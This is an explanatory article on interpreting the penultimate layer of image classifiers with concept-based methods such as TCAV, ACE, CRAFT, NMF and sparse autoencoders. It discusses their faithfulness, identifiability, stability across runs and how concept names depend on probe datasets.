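# Interpreting the last hidden layer of image classifiers, and the limits of concept-based explanations

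## What the penultimate layer is and what a concept explanation claims

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which process a picture through a series of arithmetic steps called layers. The numbers used in these steps, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures. The penultimate layer is the last hidden layer. Its output is a vector of a few hundred to a few thousand numbers, and the network computes the class scores from those numbers alone. Concept-based explanations try to make the vector understandable by splitting it into parts, giving the parts names like "stripes" or "water", and scoring how much each part matters to the decision.

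### From pixels to probabilities

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presents ResNets, a family of networks trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A ResNet takes a 224 by 224 pixel image. Its convolutional layers slide small patterns of weights across the image, and each pattern produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the pattern matches at each position. The maps become coarser and more numerous deeper in the network. The last convolutional stage produces 512 maps of 7 by 7 positions in ResNet-18, and 2,048 maps of the same size in ResNet-50.

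Global average pooling then replaces each map with the mean of its 49 values, which leaves 512 numbers in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step in place of the fully connected layers at the end of earlier networks, which were prone to overfitting. Averaging has no weights to train, and it makes the network less sensitive to where in the frame an object stands. The price is that the pooled vector no longer records positions. This vector is the activation h of the picture. (The word also covers the vector that any other layer produces for a picture or for one patch of it.)

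Vision transformers compute h differently. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the picture into square patches and fed them to the network like words in a sentence. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. They put one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patches. The token can draw on all the patches in every layer, and its final state, which is 768 numbers long in the model ViT-Base, represents the whole picture. During the first round of training, a small network with one hidden layer sits on top of the token. The token's final state becomes the penultimate layer only when a single linear layer replaces that network for fine-tuning on a particular task.

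One step remains in either design. For each class c the network holds a weight vector w_c, as long as h, and a constant b_c. From these it computes the logit, the raw score of the class:

z_c = h·w_c + b_c

The dot means: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. For ResNet-50 and 1,000 classes this takes about two million weights. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

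p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 88, 12 and 1 per cent. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) points out that a logit is easy to misread as the log-odds of its class against all the others. The difference between two logits, z_a − z_b, is the logarithm of p_a/p_b, so a part of h that raises every logit by the same amount changes no probability. Stripes may add a great deal to the "zebra" logit, but they explain why the network ranked "zebra" above "horse" only if they add less to the "horse" logit.

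### Directions, concepts and the residual

Each entry of h is a neuron. A feature direction is a vector v_k of the same length as h, along which some property of pictures is supposed to vary, and it can mix any number of neurons. It represents a single neuron when one entry of v_k is 1 and the rest are 0. Early work matched concepts to single neurons or feature maps. According to the review by Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, vectors with a weight for every neuron have since become standard, because networks spread information over many units. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) still defines its concepts neuron by neuron, but acknowledges that individual neurons inside the network rarely match features that people recognise.

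A concept is a feature direction together with the human meaning that someone gives it. A set of directions that together rebuild activations is a dictionary:

h = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + … + u_K v_K + r

The coefficient u_k states how strongly direction k is present in this picture, and the residual r is whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main extraction methods all fit this form and differ only in the constraints they put on the coefficients and directions. Multiplying both sides by w_c and adding the constant gives the logit:

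z_c = Σ_k u_k (v_k·w_c) + r·w_c + b_c

Each term u_k (v_k·w_c) is the contribution of one concept to the logit.

For example, in a toy network with three neurons, let "stripes" be the direction (1, 1, 0) and "grass" the direction (0, 1, 1), and let an image have the activation (2.5, 4.5, 3.5). The best fit gives stripes a coefficient of 2 and grass a coefficient of 3, with a residual of (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). If the weights for "zebra" are (1.5, 0.5, −0.4) and the constant is 0.4, the logit is 5.0. Stripes contribute 4.0 of this, grass 0.3, the residual 0.3 and the constant 0.4. Grass is more strongly present in the activation than stripes but contributes little to the logit. The middle neuron responds to both concepts, so its value alone can't distinguish stripes from grass.

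### Why explainers favour this layer

The number v_k·w_c is the rate at which the logit grows as the activation moves along direction k. The main attraction of using the penultimate layer is that this rate is the same for every picture. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) noted that if a network ends in average pooling and a linear layer, the part of the classifier still to be explained "will reduce to a simple linear model". From an earlier layer, the remaining computation is usually non-linear and the effect of a direction changes from picture to picture, so they could only estimate an average.

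Linearity also settles some disputes over how to score concepts. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, compared three ways to credit a concept: remove it and see how far the score falls, insert it and see how far the score rises, or multiply its coefficient by the slope of the score. When the map from coefficients to logit is linear plus a constant, all three give the same number. The credits then add up exactly to the logit of the rebuilt activation, which differs from the true logit by r·w_c. This gap can be no larger than the length of r times the length of w_c, and it is zero when r is at right angles to w_c, however large r is. A modest residual that points along w_c may still change the logit considerably.

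Measurements also support this preference. When Fel and colleagues ran three extraction methods on successive blocks of a ResNet-50, their quality measures tended to favour the last block. But a network has to separate its classes by the end, and in doing so it tends to merge the pictures of one class, so concepts that were distinct in earlier layers can blend into one. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) went back to earlier layers for this reason. The explanation is also exact only from h to the logits. It doesn't cover how the pixels produced a coefficient of 2 for "stripes", and that part of the network is highly nonlinear.

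### Three claims in one explanation

Suppose an explanation attributes the label "zebra" to stripes and a few other concepts, with a bar showing how much each one contributes. The explanation makes three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false: the direction for each concept stands for something a person can name, that direction drives the decision, and the listed concepts are enough to account for the output.

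A concept can be easy to name without influencing the label. Fel and colleagues note that "grass" may be needed to rebuild the activation of a picture of a St Bernard without being crucial to the label. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found a similar example in Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier. Patches of asphalt appear in almost every picture of a police van and form a coherent group, but the lettering "Police" was important for the class and the asphalt was not. The concepts that matter can also be unexpected. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected contained a jersey.

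It is easy to construct the reverse case, an explanation that is faithful but uninformative. If w_c itself is the only direction for class c, it accounts for the entire logit apart from the constant. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) used the classifier's own final weights in this way as their example of a perfectly faithful explanation. It is uninformative because the most we can say about the direction is that it points towards "zebra". A method can also return a direction with no meaning. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) warned that a random set of pictures, used as examples of a concept, still yields a vector, and they added a significance test to filter out such vectors.

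Whether a list of concepts is enough depends on its length and on what it has to reproduce. Any 2,048 linearly independent directions reconstruct the activations of a ResNet-50 exactly, whatever they represent, so completeness is informative only when the list is short. Reproducing the winning label is also much easier than reproducing the scores of all classes. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network gave the right label to more than 80 per cent of these collages. This is good evidence that the concepts can suffice for a label, at least in those classes. Kumar and Ahuja tested whether a simple linear rule could compute the scores of every class from the concepts. They concluded that none of the seven methods they tested was faithful to the classifier, although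 several produced visually compelling concepts.

The field's vocabulary tends to blur these claims. Lee and colleagues quote one definition that requires a concept to be important for the decision, which would rule out the asphalt. They themselves use a looser definition, in which a concept is a notion that natural language can describe, whether or not it influences the decision. "Faithful" also has more than one meaning. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) counts an explanation as highly faithful if the direction it describes strongly affects the prediction, which is the claim about influence. Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation faithful if a surrogate, a rule whose only input is the explanation, reproduces the classifier's output. Their sense is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, and a single influential direction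 does not satisfy it.

### From TCAV to sparse autoencoders

This line of work began with TCAV, from Kim and colleagues. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a linear classifier finds the direction that separates their activations from those of random pictures, called a concept activation vector (CAV). TCAV requires the user to choose the concept in advance. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues removed that requirement with ACE, which cuts the pictures of a class into segments and groups the segments by their activations. ICE, from Zhang and colleagues, replaced the grouping with non-negative matrix factorization, which writes activations as sums of a few non-negative directions and makes it possible to measure what the explanation loses. CRAFT applied the same factorization to the pooled activations of image crops, so that grass at the top and grass at the bottom of the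 frame count as one concept. The newest methods use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a few active entries from a large dictionary. These became popular in research on language models, and *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is one of several works that applied them to vision. They work at a much larger scale than the earlier methods. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives the dictionary's size as twice to more than a hundred times the length of the activation, with over 100,000 entries in some cases, far too many for people to name by hand.

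### Heatmaps and models with a concept layer

Pixel heatmaps, also known as saliency or attribution maps, are an older kind of explanation that colours a picture by how much each region matters to the score. One type follows directly from the linear step described above. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) observed that average pooling and the final layer are both sums, so one can weight the feature maps by w_c at each position before adding up the positions. The weighted grid is a heatmap, and its total is the logit, up to the constant and a scale factor. This kind of heatmap therefore splits the logit by position in the image, while a concept explanation splits it by direction in feature space.

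A heatmap shows which regions of a picture led to a label, but the viewer has to guess what the network found there. A concept explanation tries to identify what it found. Fel and colleagues open the CRAFT paper with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". CRAFT returned two concepts, which its developers interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in pictures of people with shovels. These names are also guesses, but people can check them against other pictures with the same concept. Kim and colleagues add that a heatmap covers only one picture, so anyone who wants to know what matters for a whole class has to look through many heatmaps.

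TCAV and its successors are post-hoc, meaning they explain a finished classifier without changing its weights. A concept bottleneck model instead has a built-in layer of named concepts, from which it computes its class scores. In the version that *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) describes, each class score is a sum of signed concept contributions and a constant, the same formula as above with no residual. The claims about influence and completeness then hold by construction. In the usual supervised form, training requires concept labels, and the model often loses some accuracy. The names may still not match what the layer's entries encode. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe concept leakage, in which the entry for a named concept also carries other information that helps predict the class. They also report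 an experiment in which models still gave values for a concept after researchers masked the part of the picture that contained it.

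## Choosing the directions

Nothing in a finished classifier marks out one set of directions as its concepts, so whoever wants to explain it has to pick a method that produces a dictionary. Most of these methods solve the same equation. Put the activations of n pictures or patches into a matrix A, one per row. The method computes a matrix of coefficients U, with one row per picture, and a dictionary V, with one direction per row, so that

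A ≈ UV

Each row of this equation is the earlier formula for h without the residual. Many pairs of U and V fit equally well, so each method adds its own constraint to narrow the choice.

| Method | Constraint | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | V is the identity matrix, so U = A | One neuron responds to one property |
| CAVs | Labelled examples determine each row of V; UV need not be close to A | A flat boundary separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it |
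| K-means (ACE) | Each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise 0 | Each patch shows one concept |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The rows of V have length 1 and are at right angles | Concepts are uncorrelated and lie at right angles |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | U and V have no negative entries | Activations are never negative, and concepts only add up |
| Semi-NMF | U has no negative entries | Concepts only add up |
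| Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) | V consists of blocks, one for each concept and one for the remainder | Patches of one concept lie near a common subspace |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes U from A, with few non-zero entries per row | Any one picture contains few of the many concepts |

### Single neurons and labelled examples

Using each neuron as a direction requires no fitting and leaves no residual, but other directions in the same space can be easier to interpret. Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens measured the difference on a ResNet-50 in *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers*. An earlier method of theirs rotates the axes of the activation space so that each image patch activates only a few of them. They matched each neuron and each rotated axis to the concept it detected best in an annotated dataset, and scored the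 match from 0 to 1 by the overlap between the area where it responds and the area that annotators marked. The scores added up to 91 for the neurons and 125 for the rotated axes. Favouring directions that strongly affect the prediction raised the total to 132.

A CAV is the vector perpendicular to the boundary that a linear classifier draws between pictures with a concept and pictures without it. According to Doumanoglou and colleagues, such a flat boundary works to a large extent in the layers near the output. Each CAV is named after its concept, though the example pictures can make that name misleading. CAVs are not fitted to reconstruct activations, so ten of them may leave most of h unaccounted for. The CAVs of two concepts that usually occur together, such as "sky" and "clouds", may also be almost parallel.

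### Clusters, components and parts

ACE, from Ghorbani and colleagues, works on about 50 pictures of one class. It cuts each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures. It enlarges every segment to the classifier's input size, ignoring its proportions, and records the activation at a late layer. K-means then groups the activations by repeatedly assigning each one to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the mean of its group. ACE discards segments whose activations lie far from their centre and uses the centres as the directions. The procedure relies on earlier evidence that distances between activations in late layers track how similar two pictures look to people. Its main limitation is that a segment can belong to only one group, so a patch showing a paw on grass has to count as either paw or grass.

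PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. (Singular value decomposition, which some methods use instead, does the same without first subtracting the mean.) For a given number of directions, no other dictionary has a smaller squared error. Fel and colleagues pointed out PCA's drawbacks in 2023. PCA may miss the dog's head in a set of dog pictures, because a property that every picture shares doesn't vary. It also uses negative coefficients, which are hard to interpret because it isn't clear what a picture with minus two units of "fur" would look like. Its reconstructions can contain negative entries too, although a ResNet's real activations never do.

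NMF rules out negative numbers altogether. It applies to a ResNet because the network sets negative values to zero before pooling, and averaging can't make them negative again. Since nothing can cancel, each direction tends to stand for a part that is added to others. ICE runs NMF on the vectors at each position of the feature maps. CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues, proceeds as follows:

1. Collect the pictures that the classifier assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, since the aim is to explain the classifier and not the labels.
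2. Cut random crops from these pictures, enlarge them to the input size and compute their pooled activations.
3. Find the non-negative U and V that minimise the squared error of A ≈ UV.
4. For a new picture, keep V and solve for the non-negative coefficients that bring uV closest to h.

The last hidden layer of a vision transformer has negative entries, so ordinary NMF doesn't apply to it. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) instead uses semi-NMF, which keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets the directions have entries of either sign.

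### Subspaces and sparse autoencoders

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) allows a concept to span several directions. The method groups the vectors from the feature maps so that each group lies near a low-dimensional subspace, then runs PCA within each group and keeps the leading components. One further subspace, orthogonal to all the others, holds whatever the concepts miss. Every activation then splits exactly into one vector per concept and one for the remainder. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues explain in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that the contributions therefore add up to the full logit. However, a "wheel" subspace with five dimensions doesn't reduce to a single number, and two patches can both score highly on it while differing in ways that matter to the classifier.

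A sparse autoencoder computes the coefficients in one pass. An encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and sets most of the results to zero. In the common TopK version, it keeps only the k largest. Multiplying the remaining coefficients by the dictionary V gives the reconstruction. Gradient descent on small batches adjusts both matrices to reduce the squared error. This makes it practical to train one dictionary on all the classes together. Fel and colleagues trained theirs on the whole of ImageNet, which yields more than 250 million patches per pass for DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

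The extra capacity improved the fit. With 2,000 directions on DINOv2 and similar sparsity, the TopK autoencoder explained about 90 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 67 per cent for semi-NMF. DINOv2 isn't a classifier, although people often turn it into one by adding a linear layer, so these figures measure how well the methods reconstruct activations of this kind, not how well they explain a particular set of class scores.

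### What the fits leave out

Fel and colleagues made the most direct comparison on classifiers in 2023. They ran PCA, K-means and NMF on the penultimate layers of three ImageNet networks, separately for ten classes with 16,000 inputs each, and averaged the results.

| Measure | Network | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Relative error | EfficientNetV2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
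| Relative error | MobileNetV2 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Share of coefficients at zero | ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Share of coefficients at zero | EfficientNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Share of coefficients at zero | MobileNetV2 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Instability | ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Instability | EfficientNetV2 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Instability | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

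The relative error is the size of the residual divided by the size of the activations. The share of coefficients that are zero measures sparsity. When more of them are zero, a reader has fewer concepts to consider for each picture. K-means uses one direction per picture, so its share of 0.95 corresponds to about 20 directions. To measure instability, Fel and colleagues repeated the extraction on different subsets of the pictures, found the best pairing of directions between two runs, and computed how far apart the directions in each pair pointed. A value of 0 means that both runs produced the same directions.

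Two further measures compare the rebuilt activations with the real ones. The first is the distance between their overall distributions, which on ResNet-50 was 0.17 for PCA and 0.21 for both K-means and NMF. The second is the distance from each rebuilt activation to the nearest real ones, which shows whether the method produces activations that would never occur in the network. PCA did worst on this measure on ResNet-50, with 0.36 against 0.29 for the other two. Fel and colleagues chose NMF as the best compromise, and on ResNet-50 its relative error is only 0.03 higher than PCA's. The gap in stability is harder to judge. K-means and NMF directions have no negative entries here, so any two of them point in broadly similar directions even if they are largely unrelated. PCA directions have entries of both signs and lack this built-in similarity.

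The errors are large. With NMF on ResNet-50, the residual is more than half as long as the activation. Measured by squared length, NMF misses about 32 per cent of the activations, K-means misses 44 per cent, and even PCA, which has the smallest possible error for a given number of directions, misses 29 per cent.

Leaving out the residual r causes an error of r·w_c in the logit. For the NMF explanation, this error would at worst be 57 per cent of the largest logit that an activation of that length could produce. If r pointed in a random direction among 2,048 dimensions, the error would typically be about 1 per cent. But r isn't random, because it contains differences between the pictures that the chosen directions don't capture, and the classifier may well use some of them. None of these methods uses w_c to fit the dictionary, so a feature that varies little but strongly affects the decision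 can end up in the residual. A bar chart of concept contributions should therefore include a bar for the residual. Tests of faithfulness separately measure whether removing the residual changes the classifier's output.

### Why the data do not fix the directions

A perfect reconstruction would still leave the directions open. For any invertible K by K matrix R,

UV = (UR)(R⁻¹V)

The new coefficients UR and the new directions R⁻¹V give the same reconstruction and residual. There are infinitely many such matrices R, and the reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the resulting directions.

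Suppose a network's last hidden layer has two neurons and an image has the activation h = (3, 1). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the coefficients are 3 and 1. With the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), they are 2 and 1, because 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1). The coefficient of (1, 0) falls from 3 to 2 even though only the other direction has changed. So a concept's coefficient depends on the other directions in the dictionary as well as its own.

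The contributions also change. If the class weights are (2, −1) and the constant is zero, the logit is 5. In the dictionary with (0, 1), the concept (1, 0) contributes 6 and the other concept −1. In the dictionary with (1, 1), they contribute 4 and 1. Both explanations are exact, but the other concept counts against the class when its direction is (0, 1) and in favour of it when its direction is (1, 1).

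Constraints rule out some of these alternatives. PCA allows only rotations, and requiring the coefficients to be uncorrelated excludes those too, unless two components have the same variance. A sparse autoencoder excludes any R that would make most of the coefficients non-zero. The alternatives that NMF excludes depend on the data. Both dictionaries in the example are non-negative and give non-negative coefficients for (3, 1), so both are valid NMF solutions for that picture. Adding a picture with the activation (1, 3) rules out the dictionary with (1, 1), which would need a coefficient of −2. But the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3) also fit both pictures, with each picture consisting of a single concept. One dictionary remains only when there are pictures on both axes, such as (2, 0) and (0, 5).

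Mathematicians have worked out when this happens in general. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) calls a factorization identifiable if it is unique except for the order and scale of its directions. The simplest sufficient condition is that every concept has a picture containing only that concept and a neuron responding only to it. A weaker condition, that both the coefficients and the directions are "sufficiently scattered", is also enough. For the coefficients, this means the cone they span contains a certain round cone that touches every wall of the non-negative region. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that the data must then reach every wall, so each concept must be completely absent from some pictures. Each concept must also have some neurons that do not respond to it at all.

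Classifiers are unlikely to satisfy this condition. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) observes that the coefficients usually meet it because they are sparse, but that in many applications the directions don't. The theorem also covers only exact factorizations, and an NMF with a relative error of 0.57 is far from exact. Non-negativity makes the directions easier to read but doesn't establish that they are the only ones that fit the data.

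Other methods can also fail when concepts are correlated. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) asked when a method is certain to recover the properties that generated a set of pictures. PCA is certain to do so only if these properties are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie at right angles in the activation space. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent coefficients, doesn't need right angles, but it requires the properties to be independent, with at most one normally distributed. Real pictures often don't meet these conditions. In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, apparently because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training data have dark backgrounds. An explanation that merged "dark" and "jack-o'-lantern" into one direction would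 hide the cause of the mistake. Leemann and colleagues proposed methods that also examine which pixels affect each coefficient. These can separate correlated properties if each property affects the picture in a sufficiently distinct way.

### Whether the same directions come back

Since the correct directions are usually unknown, researchers often train a dictionary twice and check whether the directions agree. If they don't, the method and the data together don't determine a single set of directions. Sparse autoencoders do poorly on this test. In 2025, Fel and colleagues matched directions from different runs on DINOv2 and measured their average cosine similarity, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A TopK autoencoder scored 0.54 and Semi-NMF scored 0.93. Fel and colleagues interpreted 0.54 to mean that about half the concepts returned and new ones replaced the rest.

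Their remedy was the archetypal autoencoder, which requires every direction to be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, they used weighted averages of 32,000 K-means centres. A relaxed version, which lets the directions differ slightly from these averages, reached a similarity of 0.93 and fitted the data almost as well as the TopK autoencoder.

*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found a simpler explanation for the improvement. Every archetypal run starts with the same K-means centres as its dictionary, so the dictionaries are identical before training. On patches from DINOv2, the distance between two runs (lower is better) was 0.43 for an ordinary autoencoder with random starting directions and 0.24 for the archetypal one. An ordinary autoencoder that started from the same centres, with no archetypal constraint, reached 0.07. In a separate test on a language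 model, archetypal autoencoders were given different random starts. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while ordinary autoencoders reached 0.17.

The vision experiment is strong evidence that the high agreement came mostly from the shared starting point, although it used only pictures of one class, rabbits, and neither experiment varied the settings. Fixing the starting point is a reasonable way to get the same explanation twice, but it gives no reason to think that the data favour those directions over others.

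Other experiments found better agreement without a shared start. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) measured a similarity of 0.84 for TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, with a different dictionary size and training recipe. They warn that the recipe strongly affects stability, so neither 0.54 nor 0.84 is a fixed property of the method. They also showed that stable directions don't guarantee stable coefficients. Each of their autoencoders used 40 directions per patch, and after matching, the two sets of active directions had an overlap of only 0.52, so two runs typically shared about 27 of the 40. Two dictionaries could therefore contain nearly the same concepts and still give noticeably different explanations of the same picture.

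One cause is the encoder, which has to estimate all the coefficients in a single pass. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested this with artificial activations built from known directions. They kept a trained dictionary fixed and solved for the best coefficients of each activation separately. In one setting, this raised the correlation with the true coefficients from 0.83 to 0.98. They then built ConSDL, which solves for the coefficients this way throughout training. Across two vision and two language models, its directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, and its coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78. The averages for six kinds of sparse autoencoder were about 0.71 and 0.57. On the penultimate layer of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 directions recurred between runs with a similarity above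 0.7, compared with 4,000 for a standard autoencoder. ConSDL is slower to train.

Results from language models suggest that more computing power alone won't solve the problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 per cent of an autoencoder's 131,000 directions appeared in runs with different random starts. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), longer training does not remove the unstable directions. But there is also a large group of stable directions, which collapses when the autoencoder is trained on a network with random weights, so the stable directions reflect something the network has learned.

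Agreement between runs is still only indirect evidence, since a method can make the same mistake every time. In the artificial data of Choi and colleagues, dictionaries that agreed more between runs tended to be closer to the true one, with a correlation of 0.90. In 2025, Fel and colleagues ran a more realistic test with collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. They tested whether a given object's presence could be predicted from a single coefficient. On ResNet-50, accuracy was 96 per cent for archetypal autoencoders, 83 per cent for semi-NMF and 82 per cent for TopK autoencoders. The two lower figures are less impressive than they look, because always answering "absent" would be right 80 per cent of the time with 20 possible objects and 56 per cent with 9.

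### What the user still has to decide

The number of directions is usually set by habit. Grobrügge and colleagues call such numbers arbitrary, noting that ICE used 10 per class while ACE and CRAFT used 25. Their own method uses the average number of segments that an automatic segmentation tool finds in the pictures. The number chosen determines how fine the concepts are. When Choi and colleagues made their CLIP dictionary four times larger and allowed more active directions per picture, six related directions, for features such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies, replaced a single direction for golden retrievers. Standard autoencoders kept almost the same broad direction at both sizes. Neither level of detail is wrong, but "golden retriever" and "muzzle" explain the same decision differently.

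The user also decides what to feed in. A whole picture gives one activation that mixes everything in it, so concepts that always appear together are hard to separate. Smaller pieces help, but each way of cutting has side effects. ACE's segments need filler around them, which can affect the activation. CRAFT uses rectangular crops because modern classifiers are often trained on crops. Feature-map positions, as in ICE and MCD, need no cutting, but the resulting regions are blocky. In a ResNet, h is the average of the vectors at all positions, so their coefficients and residuals average to those of the whole picture. This doesn't hold for crops, which pass through the network separately, so a dictionary that fits the crops well may fit the full picture less well.

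Finally, the user can build one dictionary per class or one for all classes. ACE, ICE and CRAFT normally build one per class, which keeps the list short and suited to the pictures being explained. But "grass" in the dictionary for St Bernards and "grass" in the one for cows are separate directions, each grouped with different other directions, and as the example of (3, 1) shows, their coefficients aren't directly comparable. Merging the dictionaries doesn't help much, because 25 directions for each of 1,000 classes makes 25,000, far more than the 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50, so the same activation would have many exact decompositions. A shared sparse autoencoder has just as many directions, but it learns them together and uses the same rule to choose coefficients for every class. It is therefore the more natural choice for explaining why a classifier scored one class above another, as long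 as the user checks how much of the explanation changes when the autoencoder is retrained.

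## Saying what a direction stands for

Each direction in a dictionary is a list of numbers without a name. The name usually comes from the pictures in which the direction is strongest, from pictures whose contents people have already labelled, or from a vision-language model that describes pictures in words.

### The strongest examples

CRAFT, from Fel and colleagues, shows the image crops with the largest coefficients for each concept. For the class "chain saw", its developers interpreted the groups of crops as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Showing crops takes little time, needs no labels and works for any direction.

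Naming a direction from the ten pictures where it is most active ignores the rest of its range. Suppose a direction is active in 10,000 pictures, with an average coefficient of 8 in the top ten and 1 in the others. Contributions to a logit are proportional to coefficients, so the top ten account for less than 1 per cent of the concept's total contribution across these pictures. The picture that someone wants explained is almost certainly one of the other 9,990, which had no influence on the name.

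A neuron's name often fits only the pictures that activate it most strongly. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) names neurons automatically, and its developers checked the names of the most interpretable neurons in two ResNets. The names matched the top 0.1 per cent of pictures well, but pictures in the top 1 and 5 per cent were often only slightly related to them. Names for colours continued to fit better than names for more complex concepts.

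Some of this is expected. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, each class makes up 0.1 per cent of the pictures, so even a perfect detector of one class would run out of matching pictures after the top 0.1 per cent. If the coefficients beyond that point are close to zero, the name is fine, but if they are still half as large as the maximum, the direction also responds to something the name leaves out.

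The middle of the range can also reveal biases. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model whose known bias was visible in pictures from the middle range but not in the highest-scoring ones. This experiment used output neurons, which hold the class scores, so it is only indirect evidence about directions in the penultimate layer. But sampling pictures from several levels of a coefficient, including near zero, takes little effort, and anyone naming a direction should do it.

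Vision-language models save labour when a dictionary has many directions to name. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to score how well each word in a list fits each picture, and picks the word whose scores best match the neuron's activations. Another approach is to arrange the strongest examples in a collage and have a model describe it briefly. Like a person looking at the collage, the model has only the strongest examples to go on, and it describes what they have in common. If the collage shows golden retrievers on lawns, "golden retriever" is a good description even if the direction responds to the dogs' colour or the grass. A better test of the name is to compare the coefficients for new pictures of retrievers indoors and lawns without dogs.

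### Labelled pictures

Matching a direction with labels requires a probe dataset in which annotators have marked what each picture contains. NetDissect, a widely used method, finds the areas where a neuron responds most strongly and names the neuron after the label whose marked areas best overlap them. An overlap score of 0.04 out of 1 is enough for NetDissect to name a neuron. The method ignores moderate responses and can only choose among the dataset's labels.

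Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the result depends on the probe dataset. They explained one classifier, a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene, with two datasets: 19,733 pictures from ADE20k and 10,103 from Pascal. Their simplest method predicted the classifier's output from the labelled contents of each picture, with a penalty for using many concepts. These were the concepts with the largest weights for four of the scenes:

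| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

NetDissect's names also changed with the dataset. Of 123 neurons that received a name from both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 received very different ones. Neuron 239, for example, was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron may respond to both concepts. A draft supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* counts 69 such neurons instead of 60 and reports that only 7 passed the threshold for both names. But that check can miss a second meaning, because a neuron can't overlap with pool tables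 in a dataset that has none.

For the third method, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for 32 concepts on the penultimate layer. The CAVs detected their concepts well, on average ranking a picture with the concept above one without it 92 per cent of the time in ADE20k and 88 per cent in Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, with 0.27 for "ceiling" and 0.01 for "bag". The layer has 512 neurons, and two random vectors in a space that size typically have a similarity about 0.04 above or below zero, so most of these pairs were barely more alike than unrelated vectors.

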